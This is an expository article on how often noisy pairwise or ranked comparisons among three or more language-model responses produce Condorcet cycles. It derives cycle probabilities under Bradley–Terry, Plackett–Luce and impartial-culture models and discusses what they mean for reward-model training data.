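# How often noisy comparisons of a few responses produce Condorcet cycles

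## Majority preferences, cycles, and the difference between a population and a sample

A Condorcet cycle is a set of options in which a majority prefers each option to the next and the last option to the first. It can arise even when every person has a consistent ranking. Here the options are responses, such as answers that a language model has written to one question, and the people are raters who judge which response is better. The smallest example needs three raters and three responses. The first rater ranks the responses A, B, C from best to worst, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B.

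Raters one and three put A above B, raters one and two put B above C, and raters two and three put C above A. The majority therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 2 to 1. Whichever response is named the group's favourite, two of the three raters prefer the same alternative to it.

The effect is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who described it in 1785 in an essay on the probability of majority decisions. Voting by pairs is much older, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces it to Ramon Llull in the Middle Ages. Condorcet's essay had fallen into neglect when Guilbaud (1952), in *Theories of the General Interest and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*, returned to it and coined the term "Condorcet effect". Monjardet notes in *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper* that English-speaking readers mostly cited Guilbaud's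 paper for one formula, which gives the limiting probability of a cycle among three tied options, a little under 9%. The recent interest comes from training language models on human preferences. Developers collect comparisons from raters and use them to fit a reward model, a program that gives every response a single score. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, when no pair is tied, such scores can agree with every majority verdict if and only if the verdicts contain no cycle.

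### Population preference, estimated preference and margin

The population preference for A over B, written P(A, B), is the probability that a randomly chosen member of a population prefers A to B. If nobody is indifferent, P(B, A) is 1 − P(A, B), and a majority prefers A whenever P(A, B) exceeds one half. The margin is the distance between P(A, B) and one half, so a preference of 0.58 has a margin of 0.08, and a tie has a margin of zero.

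The estimated preference for A over B is the share of a finite set of comparisons between them that favoured A. In the three-rater example it is two thirds. The population has a cycle if P(A, B), P(B, C) and P(C, A) all exceed one half, and the data have one if the three corresponding shares do. A spurious cycle is a cycle in the estimated preferences when the population preferences have none.

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Three responses in a cycle have no such winner among them, but a larger set can contain both a cycle and a winner. Liu and colleagues give an example of four responses where the first three form a cycle and the fourth beats them all, with preferences of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51.

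Consistent individual rankings also limit how strong a majority cycle can be. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because all three together form a cycle. The sum P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A) is the average number of these statements that a rater agrees with, so it cannot exceed 2. Condorcet's three rankings reach this limit, with a two-thirds majority on each pair.

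### Why it is enough to look at triples

If no pair is tied, whenever there is a cycle of any length, there is also a cyclic triple, which is three responses that form a cycle by themselves. Checking triples is therefore enough to determine whether a cycle exists. Liu and colleagues prove this by considering the shortest cycle.

If any set of responses forms a cycle, where each beats the next and the last beats the first, then some three responses form a cycle. In a shortest cycle, response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and so on up to response r, which beats 1. This cycle has at least three members, since two responses cannot both beat each other. If it has exactly three, it is the cycle we need. If it has more, then r cannot beat 2, because responses 2 through r would then form a shorter cycle. So 2 beats r, and since 1 beats 2 and r beats 1, responses 1, 2 and r form a cycle.

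The argument needs the absence of ties at the step where one of 2 and r has to beat the other. With ties, it can fail even with four raters. If they rank four responses ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA, an arrangement that Liu and colleagues use in one of their proofs, then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by 3 to 1. But A and C tie 2 to 2, as do B and D, so the four responses form a cycle that contains no cyclic triple.

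Four raters who rank three responses cannot produce a majority cycle. Each of the cycle's three majorities would need at least three votes, or nine in total, but four rankings supply at most eight because each can agree with at most two of the three majorities. With an odd number of complete rankings, no two responses can tie, so checking every set of three responses is enough to detect any cycle.

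### Two models in which the population never cycles

To say how often sampling alone creates a cycle, one needs a population that has none. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a positive weight, here a for A, b for B and c for C, and sets

P(A, B) = a / (a + b).

If responses A, B and C have weights 3, 2 and 1, a rater prefers A to B with probability 3/5, B to C with probability 2/3, and A to C with probability 3/4. Reward models typically use the same formula, written in terms of a score that is the logarithm of the weight.

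The Bradley–Terry formula covers one pair at a time. The Luce ranking model, which most texts call Plackett–Luce, extends it to whole rankings. It builds a ranking from the top by picking responses one after another, each time in proportion to the weights of those still left. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is therefore

a / (a + b + c) × b / (b + c).

With the same weights this is 3/6 × 2/3, or one third. (Liu and colleagues warn against confusing their "Luce model" with Plackett–Luce, but the ranking formula they print is the Plackett–Luce formula.)

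The two models give the same probabilities for every pair. A ranks above B when A is picked before B. When the first of the two is picked, it is A with probability a / (a + b), the Bradley–Terry probability, no matter which other responses are on the list or have already been picked. For example, if A, B and C have weights 3, 2 and 1, A ranks above B in the rankings A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. Their probabilities are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/10, which add up to 3/5, or 3 / (3 + 2).

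A second proof, in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026), gives each response a random waiting time, exponentially distributed with the response's weight as its rate, and ranks the responses from shortest wait to longest. A beats B when its waiting time is shorter, which again has probability a / (a + b). *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes that restricting the model to any subset of the responses, not just a pair, gives the same model with the same weights. This relies on Luce's choice axiom, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) calls the model's defining property. Under this axiom, the relative chance of picking one response over another does not depend on which other responses are available.

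Neither model can have a cycle in its population preferences, because A beats B exactly when a is larger than b, and a cycle would require a > b > c > a. If all the weights are equal, every ranking is equally likely and every pair is tied. This case is called the impartial culture, and it is the oldest and most studied model in the field.

A small sample from such a population can still produce a cycle. Three raters who each rank three responses produce one only if they hold the three rankings of the opening example, one each, or the three reversed rankings. Under the weights 3, 2 and 1, the first set occurs with probability 6 × 1/3 × 1/12 × 1/10 = 1/60, as does the second. About one such panel in thirty will therefore produce a cycle among responses whose true order is A, B, C.

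The Bradley–Terry and Luce models rule out cycles in a population's majority preferences, but such cycles can occur. If a third of a population holds each of Condorcet's rankings, its majority preferences cycle, and no choice of weights will reproduce them. The models are useful here as a baseline in which every cycle is noise, but they are not evidence that every cycle is noise in real populations.

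### Separate comparisons and full rankings

Two common ways of collecting the data lead to different cycle probabilities even when the population preferences are identical. One is to collect full rankings, where each rater orders all the responses, as the sixty voters do in Condorcet's own example, which Guilbaud reprints.

| Ranking | Raters | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
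| A, B, C | 23 | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 17 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 60 | 33 | 42 | 35 |

All three totals exceed thirty, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The columns show that the cycle arises because each majority is a different coalition. As Guilbaud observes, no voter belongs to all three.

With separate comparisons, the verdicts on different pairs are statistically independent. This happens when each rater judges only one pair, or when raters judge several pairs and make independent errors on each. *The Epistemic Approach to Voting*, a set of Harvard lecture notes (Singh and de Raaij, 2026), uses an example with thirteen verdicts on each pair.

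| Pair | Verdicts for the first | Verdicts for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 5 |
| B and C | 11 | 2 |
| C and A | 7 | 6 |

This is also a cycle, though its last link has a margin of only one vote. The totals do not show which method produced them. Thirteen full rankings would give exactly the same table if six were A > B > C, five were B > C > A and two were C > A > B. Judging how surprising a cycle is requires knowing how the comparisons were made, and published tables of win rates often leave this out.

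The method matters because the comparisons within a ranking depend on each other. Suppose all three responses are tied. In separate comparisons, "A over B" and "B over C" occur together with probability 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. In a full ranking, they occur together only if the rater's order is A, B, C, which has probability 1/6. A rater who has put A above B is less likely than not to put B above C, since B has already lost once. Liu and colleagues give a covariance of −1/12 between any two of the three statements that make up a cycle, each of which has a variance of 1/4. Because this covariance is negative, tied responses cycle less often under full rankings than under separate comparisons.

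Independence also allows a single rater to be inconsistent, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Singh and de Raaij find this fairly unrealistic and turn to the Mallows model, which amounts to redrawing a rater's verdicts until they form a ranking. Their objection applies well to voters filling in a ballot, but is much weaker for a labelling project in which each person judges only one pair of answers and so can't contradict themselves.

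### Two readings of a cycle in the data

When a set of comparisons shows a cycle, what has one learned? That depends on whom the raters stand for.

Sometimes the voters are the whole population of interest, as when a committee of three must choose among three drafts. If its members hold Condorcet's rankings, the cycle is a fact about the committee, and there is no larger population for it to misrepresent. No one is mistaken, and collecting more data would mean asking people whose views are irrelevant. Guilbaud describes this outlook as the double hypothesis that preferences are purely a matter of order and that "all that really exists is the individual orders of preference". On this view, even a one-vote margin is real, and so is the difficulty that a majority prefers another draft to whichever one the committee chooses.

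More often the raters are a sample. A company that hires a few dozen people to compare answers wants to know what its millions of users would prefer, and the raters' majority is an estimate of the users' majority. That estimate can be wrong, and it can show a cycle that doesn't exist among the users. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, showed this with election surveys from the United States, France and Germany. They treated each survey as the population, drew small samples from it 10,000 times, and compared the majorities in the samples with those in the full survey. In the German survey of 1976, majorities preferred the Social Democrats to the Christian Democrats and both to the Free Democrats, so there was no cycle. About 2% of samples of three voters nevertheless showed a spurious one.

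In the same experiment, only 11% of the three-voter samples recovered the correct order, and roughly 87% gave a wrong order without a cycle. A wrong order was more likely than a cycle in all the surveys. It is also harder to notice, because it looks just like a correct one. Anyone who treats the raters as a sample therefore has reason to worry about small margins even when the data contain no cycles.

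Condorcet held a stronger version of the sampling view, in which the raters are estimating a truth. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, calls this the "rationalist" approach, as opposed to the "relativist" one, which takes disagreement to reflect different values. Suppose the sixty voters are judging which of three policies reduces crime the most, and each gets any given comparison right with the same probability p above one half. The policies have a true order, so at least one majority in the cycle must be wrong. The most likely ranking is the one that agrees with the most individual verdicts. Here that is B, C, A, which agrees with 104 of the 180 and overrides only the weakest majority, the 33 to 27 for A over B. The ranking A, B, C agrees with only 100. If p is 0.6, the data are about five times as likely under B, C, A as under A, B, C, which is useful evidence but far from proof.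 Young's calculation treats each voter's three verdicts as independent, which he admits is a simplification.

The two versions of the sampling view differ on whether a cycle can ever be correct. If there is a true order of merit, every cycle is an error. If the target is the majority preference of a population, the population itself may cycle, and a larger sample will then confirm the cycle. When the population has no ties, sample cycles become rarer as the sample grows, unless the population's own majority preferences form a cycle. *Behavioral Social Choice*, by Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues, contrasts this result with the usual findings for the impartial culture, in which every pair is tied in the population. An odd number of full rankings can never produce a tie, so any cycle or order in such a sample is an artefact of sampling, and adding raters will not remove it.

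Confusing a sample of raters with the whole population can change what a theorem seems to prove. Liu and colleagues show that, for a fixed panel of at least three raters whose rankings follow the Luce model with bounded weights, a cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of responses grows. They conclude that reward models cannot capture human preferences. This is correct for someone who cares only about those raters, because no set of scores will match all of the panel's majority verdicts. But Liu and colleagues also define a preference as the expected fraction of individuals who hold it, and under the Luce model these expected fractions never produce a cycle. The logarithms of the weights are scores that fit the population exactly. If the panel is a sample, the cycles are therefore spurious and show how badly a few raters can estimate many preferences at once.

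## One comparison for each pair

A cycle requires at least three verdicts, one on each pair of three responses. Suppose a different rater judges each pair among A, B and C, so that the verdicts are independent. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, count eight possible results. In six, one response wins twice, another wins once and the third never wins, which gives a ranking. In the other two, each response wins once, and the verdicts form a cycle.

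These two cycles run in opposite directions. One has A over B, B over C and C over A, and the other reverses all three verdicts. Since the verdicts are independent, the probability of each cycle is a product, and the total is

P(A, B) × P(B, C) × P(C, A) + P(B, A) × P(C, B) × P(A, C).

If all three pairs are tied, each product is 1/8 and the total is one quarter.

### The limits under Bradley–Terry

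With Bradley–Terry weights a, b and c, the two products are

a/(a + b) × b/(b + c) × c/(c + a) and b/(a + b) × c/(b + c) × a/(c + a).

Both probabilities have the numerator abc and the same denominator, so the two directions are equally likely no matter how unequal the weights are. The direction of a single cycle therefore gives no information about which response is best.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two ways a cycle can arise when the true order is A, B, C. Either C beats A and the other two verdicts are right, or B beats A and C beats B while the verdict on A and C is right. Under Bradley–Terry, the two cycles are equally likely, which is a little surprising because the first takes one large upset and the second takes two smaller ones.

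The equality also gives an upper bound. Write p, q and r for P(A, B), P(B, C) and P(C, A). Two equal numbers are each the square root of their product, so the total is

2 × √[ p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) × r(1 − r) ].

Each factor p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, with equality only when p = 1/2. The square root is therefore at most 1/8, so the probability of a cycle is at most 1/4, and it equals 1/4 only when all three pairs are tied.

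Small differences between the responses barely lower it. Suppose raters prefer A to B with probability 0.55, and B to C with the same probability. Those are odds of 11 to 9. Odds multiply in this model, so A beats C with odds of 121 to 81, a probability of 0.599. The two directions then have probabilities 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.401 and 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.599, both about 0.121, and the total is about 24%. The probability that all three verdicts are right is 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.599, or 18%. One round of comparisons is thus more likely to produce a cycle than the true order. (The remaining 58% of the time it produces a wrong order.)

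There is also a lower bound, provided the weights are not too far apart. Set the smallest weight to 1, the largest to k and the middle one to b. The cycle probability is

2kb / [(k + b)(b + 1)(k + 1)].

Dividing the numerator and denominator by b turns (k + b)(b + 1) into k/b + b + k + 1. For b between 1 and k, this is largest at b = 1 and b = k, where the middle response ties with the worst or the best. The cycle probability is therefore smallest there, at k/(k + 1)². This minimum falls as k grows, so if no weight is more than k times another, the probability of a cycle is at least k/(k + 1)². The bound is 3/16, or about 19%, for k = 3 and about 8% for k = 10.

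The bound k/(k + 1)² equals P(1 − P), where P is the preference for the best response over the worst. If B and C tie, a cycle requires A to beat exactly one of them, which has probability 2P(1 − P). The comparison between B and C then completes the cycle half the time, so the probability of a cycle is P(1 − P).

For a given P, the cycle probability is highest when the middle weight is √k, which puts the three reward scores at equal distances.

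| Preference for best over worst | Cycle probability, middle response tied with best or worst | Cycle probability, scores evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| 0.75 | 18.8% | 20.1% |
| 0.90 | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 1.7% |

The position of the middle response has little effect on how often cycles occur. Even when nine raters in ten prefer the best response to the worst, the chance of a cycle is between one in eleven and one in nine, depending on that position. Repeating the comparisons lowers the figures in the table, because none of these populations is tied on all three pairs or has a cycle in its majority preferences.

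### How high the probability can go without Bradley–Terry

The limit of one quarter need not hold when no set of weights fits the preferences. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, found the maximum for two more general ways of making a comparison.

In what they call random sampling, each option is a random quantity, such as a lottery with several possible prizes. To compare two options, a person draws one value of each and prefers the higher, then makes fresh draws for the next pair. The exponential waiting times described earlier make Bradley–Terry a special case. In general the probability of a cycle can reach 8/27, or about 30%. Rubinstein and Segal's example has these values:

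- A is always 2.
- B is 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3.
- C is 3 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3.

A beats B with probability 2/3, B beats C with probability 5/9, and C beats A with probability 2/3. The two directions of the cycle have probabilities 20/81 and 4/81, for a total of 8/27. To prove that no example can exceed this, Rubinstein and Segal use the fact that the cycle probability is linear in each pairwise preference. Given two values of an option, shifting some probability from one to the other therefore does not lower the cycle probability in at least one of the two directions. Such shifts reduce any example to one with five values in total and one constant option, and Rubinstein and Segal use calculus to find the maximum among those.

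The other procedure, random ordering, comes from Block and Marschak. A person has several complete rankings in mind and draws one at random for each pair. This is mathematically the same as asking a new rater about each pair when every rater has a consistent ranking, so it is the version that matters most for preference data. The probability of a cycle among three responses is at most 1/3. Condorcet's three rankings reach this maximum when each has probability 1/3. Each pair then has a two-thirds majority, so the comparisons form a cycle in one direction with probability 8/27 and in the other with probability 1/27.

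With consistent rankings, the sum s of P(A, B), P(B, C) and P(C, A) is at most 2, and it is at least 1 because the same limit applies to the reverse cycle. For a given sum, the product of three probabilities is largest when they are equal, so a cycle in one direction has probability at most (s/3)³ and a cycle in the other at most ((3 − s)/3)³. The total of these two limits is highest at s = 1 and s = 2, where it equals 1/3, so the probability of a cycle in either direction is at most 1/3.

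In both examples, though, the population itself has a cycle, so many of the cycles in the verdicts reflect a real one. If the population has no majority cycle and every rater has a consistent ranking, the maximum probability of a cycle is 5/16, or about 31%. A population reaches this maximum when half its members rank the responses A, B, C, a quarter B, C, A and a quarter C, A, B. A and C then tie, A is preferred to B with probability 3/4, and so is B to C. The two possible cycles have probabilities 9/32 and 1/32. So if a large collection of independent verdicts had cycles in clearly more than a quarter of its triples, Bradley–Terry could not be right for all of them, but the population would not necessarily have a cycle.

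Rubinstein and Segal also consider a person who compares A with B, then B with C, then C with A, and remembers values only from one comparison to the next, so A has to be drawn again for the last. This memory lowers the maximum probability of a cycle to 1/4. The maximum occurs when A is 3 or 0 with equal probability, B is always 2 and C is always 1. The person sees a cycle if A is 3 in the first comparison and 0 in the last. In this example, starting with B and C prevents cycles, because the person then remembers A's value when comparing it with B.

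If someone trying to avoid cycles can choose the order of the comparisons in advance, the maximum probability of a cycle falls to 1/16 for options with two possible values and to about 0.091 for options with at most three. If they can also see the first result before choosing the next comparison, cycles never occur for two-valued options and have probability at most 1/32 for three-valued ones. Rubinstein and Segal obtained both three-valued figures numerically. For three options with the same uniform distribution, partial memory lowers the probability from 1/4 to 1/12, whatever the order. A rater who judges all three pairs in one sitting probably remembers something too, in which case the formula for independent verdicts would overstate the probability of a cycle.

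### Why few cycles do not prove a stable order

Economists often defend consistent preferences by arguing that a person with circular preferences can never settle on a choice, and so has a reason to revise them. Rubinstein and Segal reply that the pressure to revise is weak if a person forms preferences by random sampling. Such a person has no fixed ranking, yet at least 19 out of 27 sets of three verdicts, or 70%, will be consistent. They conclude that seeing only a few cycles does not prove that people have a stable order and make occasional mistakes. That seems right, but it doesn't show that people choose by random sampling, and a low count of cycles can still be evidence against pure guessing.

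In *On the method of paired comparisons* (1940), Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced the standard way to compare a judge's choices with random guessing. They had one judge compare every pair of items once and counted the cyclic triples, which they called circular triads. If the judge picks at random, each triple is cyclic with probability one quarter.

We can compute the number of cyclic triples from each item's number of wins. Every consistent triple contains exactly one item that beats the other two. An item with w wins beats both other items in w(w − 1)/2 triples, so adding these numbers over all the items gives the number of consistent triples, and the rest are cyclic. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the number of cyclic triples divided by the largest number possible. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for the most cyclic set of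 verdicts.

Their example was a dog choosing between six foods, and software documentation from the University of Tübingen reproduces the data. Meat and chocolate won four comparisons each, biscuit, pear and cheese two each, and apple one. Counting the pairs of foods that each food beat gives 6 + 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 15 consistent triples out of 20, which leaves 5 circular triads. The maximum for six items is 8, so the coefficient is 0.375. A dog choosing at random would also produce 5 circular triads on average, so this result isn't evidence of partial consistency. It doesn't show that the dog had no order of preference either, because four of the five triads depend on apple's win over meat. If that comparison had gone the other way, only one triad would remain and the coefficient would be 0.875.

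When comparisons are better than guessing but not perfect, the rate of cycles depends on how reliable they are. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) discusses a simple model in which the better item wins every comparison with the same probability p, no matter how much better it is. Three items can then form a cycle in two ways, with probabilities p²(1 − p) and (1 − p)²p, which add up to p(1 − p). At p = 0.8, the probability of a cycle is 16%.

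Asking people the same question twice tests reliability more directly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge pairs of responses they had already compared, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If people picked the response they usually prefer with probability p, independently each time, their two verdicts would agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. This estimate is rough, since the sample is small and the formula ignores the option of calling a pair about the same. It still suggests that one person's verdicts can be noisy enough to make cycles common, even without disagreement between people.

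### How many verdicts each pair gets

Published preference datasets often contain only one judgement of each comparison. Jha (2026) notes in *Whose Gold?* that PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item. Jha found few datasets that had several raters per item and kept each person's label. The experiments in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two independent judgements of every response, which many open datasets lack. One of the four datasets they used originally had a single labeler for most comparisons and several independent judgements for only a small subset.

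MultiPref is an exception. It has four verdicts on each of its 10,461 pairs, two from crowdworkers and two from experts. When *ResponseRank* (2025) trained reward models on this data, it kept only one of the four verdicts, chosen at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a language model on such comparisons.) The discarded verdicts were not redundant. Jha found that the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time, including disagreements over whether there was a tie.

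Some newer datasets have more than one comparison per pair. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) has 3,516 annotations for 1,350 pairs, an average of 2.6 per pair, and two raters of the same pair agreed on the better response 78.1% of the time. The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) includes 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each.

When each pair gets a single verdict, a cycle among three responses can appear only if all three pairs were compared. MultiPref's comparisons cover 5,323 prompts, with an average of about two per prompt. Verdicts on prompts with only one or two comparisons are just as noisy, but checking for cycles cannot detect that noise.

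## Tied responses judged by many raters

Repeating a comparison makes its majority more reliable if the population favors one of the two responses. If the population is evenly split on all three pairs, repetition doesn't make a cycle less likely. Suppose k raters compare A with B, another k compare B with C, and another k compare C with A, where k is odd. Each verdict is equivalent to a fair coin toss, so the majority on each pair is equally likely to go either way, however large k is. The three majorities are also independent, so the probability of a cycle is 1/4, the same as for single verdicts.

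Extra raters change the size of the lead, which is the number of votes for one response minus the number for the other. In a tied pair, the lead typically grows with the square root of the number of raters, while the estimated preference approaches one half. With 10,001 verdicts, the average lead is about 80 votes, and the estimated preference is usually within a percentage point of 50%. That is an accurate estimate of the population preference, but a cycle depends only on which side of one half each estimate falls. When the true preference is exactly one half, extra raters don't make either side more likely.

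### Full rankings from a few raters

With full rankings, the probability of a cycle depends on the number of raters. Under the impartial culture, three raters can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely ways. A cycle occurs only if each rater holds a different one of Condorcet's three rankings, or a different one of their three reversals. Either set of three can be assigned to the raters in six ways, so the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or 1/18.

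With five raters, the probability of a cycle rises to 5/72, or 6.9%. A cycle consists of three majority preferences, such as "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Of the 7,776 possible sets of rankings, 180 produce a cycle in which each rater agrees with two of the three preferences. Another 360 produce a cycle in which four raters agree with two and the fifth agrees with only one, for a total of 540.

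Counting soon becomes tedious, but there is a shortcut. Let q be the probability that majorities prefer both A to B and B to C. By symmetry, q is also the probability for each of the other two pairs of statements in the cycle. With an odd number of raters each statement has a majority with probability 1/2. If t is the probability that all three do, then at least one does with probability

3/2 − 3q + t.

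None of them does with probability 3q − 1/2 − t, and in that case the majorities form the reverse cycle. Adding t for the forward cycle gives

probability of a cycle = 3q − 1/2.

The probability of a cycle depends only on q, the probability that two of the majorities occur together. With separate comparisons, q is 1/4 and the probability of a cycle is again 1/4. With a single ranking, q is 1/6 and cycles never occur. With three full rankings, q is 5/27 and the probability of a cycle is 1/18.

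### The limit for many raters

A rater's score on a statement is 1 if they agree with it and 0 otherwise. Under the impartial culture, each score has variance 1/4, and a rater's scores on two of the cycle's statements have covariance −1/12, as described earlier, so their correlation is (−1/12)/(1/4) = −1/3. By the central limit theorem, the statements' total scores across many independent raters approximately follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions) with the same correlations.

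To find q, we need the probability that two normal quantities with mean zero and correlation ρ are both positive. Picture a random point in the plane that is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. Two such quantities, scaled to equal variance, are the point's coordinates along two axes, where the cosine of the angle between the axes is ρ. Both are positive when the point lies in a wedge of angle π/2 + arcsin ρ, out of a full circle of 2π. Therefore

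q = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π.

For ρ = −1/3 this is 0.196, a little below the 0.25 of independent majorities. Putting it into the formula for cycles gives

1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) = 0.0877.

The limit is therefore about 8.77%. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) reaches the same result using a formula for three normal variables. Each direction of the cycle has probability 0.0439, and each of the six possible orders has probability 0.152. Guilbaud's original derivation did not use the central limit theorem.

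| Raters | Cycle probability, separate comparisons | Cycle probability, full rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | 25% | 5.56% |
| 5 | 25% | 6.94% |
| 7 | 25% | 7.50% |
| 15 | 25% | 8.20% |
| 101 | 25% | 8.69% |
| Limit | 25% | 8.77% |

(For separate comparisons, the number of raters is the number on each pair.)

Most of the rise in the cycle rate comes with the first few raters. For odd numbers of raters, the gap to the limit is roughly nine percentage points divided by the number of raters, so seven raters are already within 1.3 points of it. A team that collects full rankings will see between a fifth and about a third as many cycles among tied responses as a team that collects separate comparisons. Because the responses are tied, any order the majorities produce is as accidental as a cycle, so fewer cycles don't mean that the raters are more careful or the majorities more trustworthy.

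Harrison-Trainor also gives a geometric reason for the lower figure. The leads of A over B, B over C and C over A can be plotted as a point in three dimensions. Their signs divide the space into eight regions, and the two cycles correspond to the opposite regions where all three signs agree. With separate comparisons, the cloud of likely results is round and fills all eight regions equally. With full rankings, the cloud is flattened along the line that runs through the two cyclic regions, and its variance along that line is a quarter of its variance in the perpendicular directions.

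Rankings cause the flattening because they limit how much each rater can change the sum of the three leads. A ranking agrees with either one or two of the cycle's three statements, so it raises or lowers the sum by exactly 1, while three independent verdicts can change it by 3. In a cycle, all three leads have the same sign and don't cancel in the sum, which is less likely when each rater can change the sum by only 1.

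### Why 1/18 is the minimum for odd numbers

The figures for full rankings rise at every step of the table, as J. S. Kelly conjectured in 1974. His general conjecture is that under the impartial culture, adding two raters always lowers the probability that some response is unbeaten, except when going from two raters to four. A companion conjecture is that adding another response also always lowers this probability. With three responses and an odd number of raters, there is either a Condorcet winner or a cycle, so a lower chance of a winner means a higher chance of a cycle.

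Fishburn, Gehrlein and Maskin (1979), in *Condorcet Proportions and Kelly's Conjectures*, proved that adding two raters has this effect for three or four responses and any odd number of raters. Their argument for three responses follows a single response, say A. Two new raters can change whether A beats both other responses only if A led or trailed at least one of them by a single vote. After the symmetric cases cancel, the proof needs only one inequality, which is that a group of raters split evenly between A and B is more likely to tie on A against C than to prefer A to C by two votes. They prove this by induction, building the group out of pairs of raters who disagree about A and B.

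In October 2026, Kim and Shin (2026) proved both conjectures for odd numbers of raters and any number of responses in *Kelly's Conjectures on Condorcet Winner Probabilities for Odd Electorates*. To compare n raters with n + 2, they start from the even panel of n + 1. Removing one rater gives the smaller panel, and adding one gives the larger. Either change can affect which of two responses has a majority only if the even panel is tied between them. This reduces the problem to showing that certain integrals over the tie probabilities are positive. The proof covers only odd numbers of raters because comparing two even panels this way would mean starting from an odd panel, which cannot tie.

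For tied responses under the impartial culture, the minimum probability of a cycle is exactly 1/18 over all odd numbers of raters from three up. This has been known for three responses since 1979, and the 2026 proof matters for larger sets of responses.

### Even numbers of raters

With an even number of raters, a majority must win by at least two votes. Each of the cycle's three statements therefore needs at least n/2 + 1 votes from n raters, or 3n/2 + 3 in total. The n rankings supply at most 2n votes, because each can agree with only two of the three statements. That is enough only with six or more raters, which again rules out four. For an odd number of raters, the same calculation requires only three. Liu and colleagues also conclude in a lemma that a cyclic triple is possible for every number of raters from three up except four.

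With six raters, a cycle among three responses needs at least four votes in each of its three comparisons, or twelve in total. Each rater can supply at most two of these votes, so each of Condorcet's three rankings must have exactly two supporters. This happens in 90 ways, and including the reverse cycle gives 180 of the 46,656 possible combinations of rankings. The probability of a cycle is therefore 5/1296, or about 0.4%, which agrees with the 1291/1296 that Fishburn and colleagues give for the probability that some response is unbeaten. With eight raters, the probability of a cycle is 0.8%.

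For even panels, the probability of a cycle has the same limit of 8.77%, because exact ties in the votes become rare as a panel grows, but it approaches that limit slowly. It is a little over 5% with 100 raters and 8.7% with 101. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, by Caizergues, de Panafieu and colleagues, calculates the corresponding gap for the probability that a particular response wins. For an even number n of raters, that probability falls short of its limit by an amount proportional to 1/√n. For odd n, the error is at most of order 1/n.

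Kelly proved that adding one rater to an odd panel of at least three lowers the probability of a cycle, and adding one to an even panel raises it. It is harder to settle whether the probability always rises from one even number of raters to the next, starting at four. Fishburn and colleagues proved that it does for three responses and a large enough number of raters, and they saw no reason to doubt the remaining cases.

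Having fewer cycles doesn't make four raters better than three, because ties take the place of the missing cycles. If a team breaks each tie with a coin toss, the cycles return. For example, suppose there are two raters and the first ranks the responses ABC. If the second chooses BCA or CAB, one pair has a clear winner and the other two are tied, and two coin tosses complete a cycle a quarter of the time. If the second chooses CBA, all three pairs are tied, and three tosses also give a cycle a quarter of the time. The second rater chooses one of these three rankings half the time, so the overall probability of a cycle is 1/8. For four raters it is 10.8%, which is higher than for any odd number of raters.

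The effect is even stronger with separate comparisons. With two verdicts on each tied pair, all three pairs have a clear majority only 1/8 of the time, so the probability of a cycle is 1/32. Tossing a coin to settle each split vote brings it back to 1/4. Readers can therefore learn little from a reported cycle rate for an even number of raters unless they also know how split votes were handled.

### A bound for every number of raters

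Lemma C.1 of Liu and colleagues shows that, under the impartial culture, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A has probability at least c for every panel of five or more raters, where c is a fixed positive constant. The probability of a cycle among three tied responses therefore does not shrink towards zero as the panel grows, which is all they need to know about it to prove their theorem about large sets of responses.

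For a fixed number m of raters, at least one of the 6^m equally likely sets of rankings produces the cycle, so the cycle's probability is at least 1/6^m. By the central limit theorem, this probability approaches a positive limit as m grows, so it stays above half that limit once m exceeds some number M. The proof can therefore take c to be the smaller of 1/6^M and half the limit.

Liu and colleagues do not compute the limit, M or c, and their theorem does not require them to. The limit is the 0.0439 found above. The proof would give a uselessly small value for c, because panels with an even number of raters need more than fifty to reach half the limit. M is therefore greater than fifty, and 1/6^M is smaller than 10^−38.

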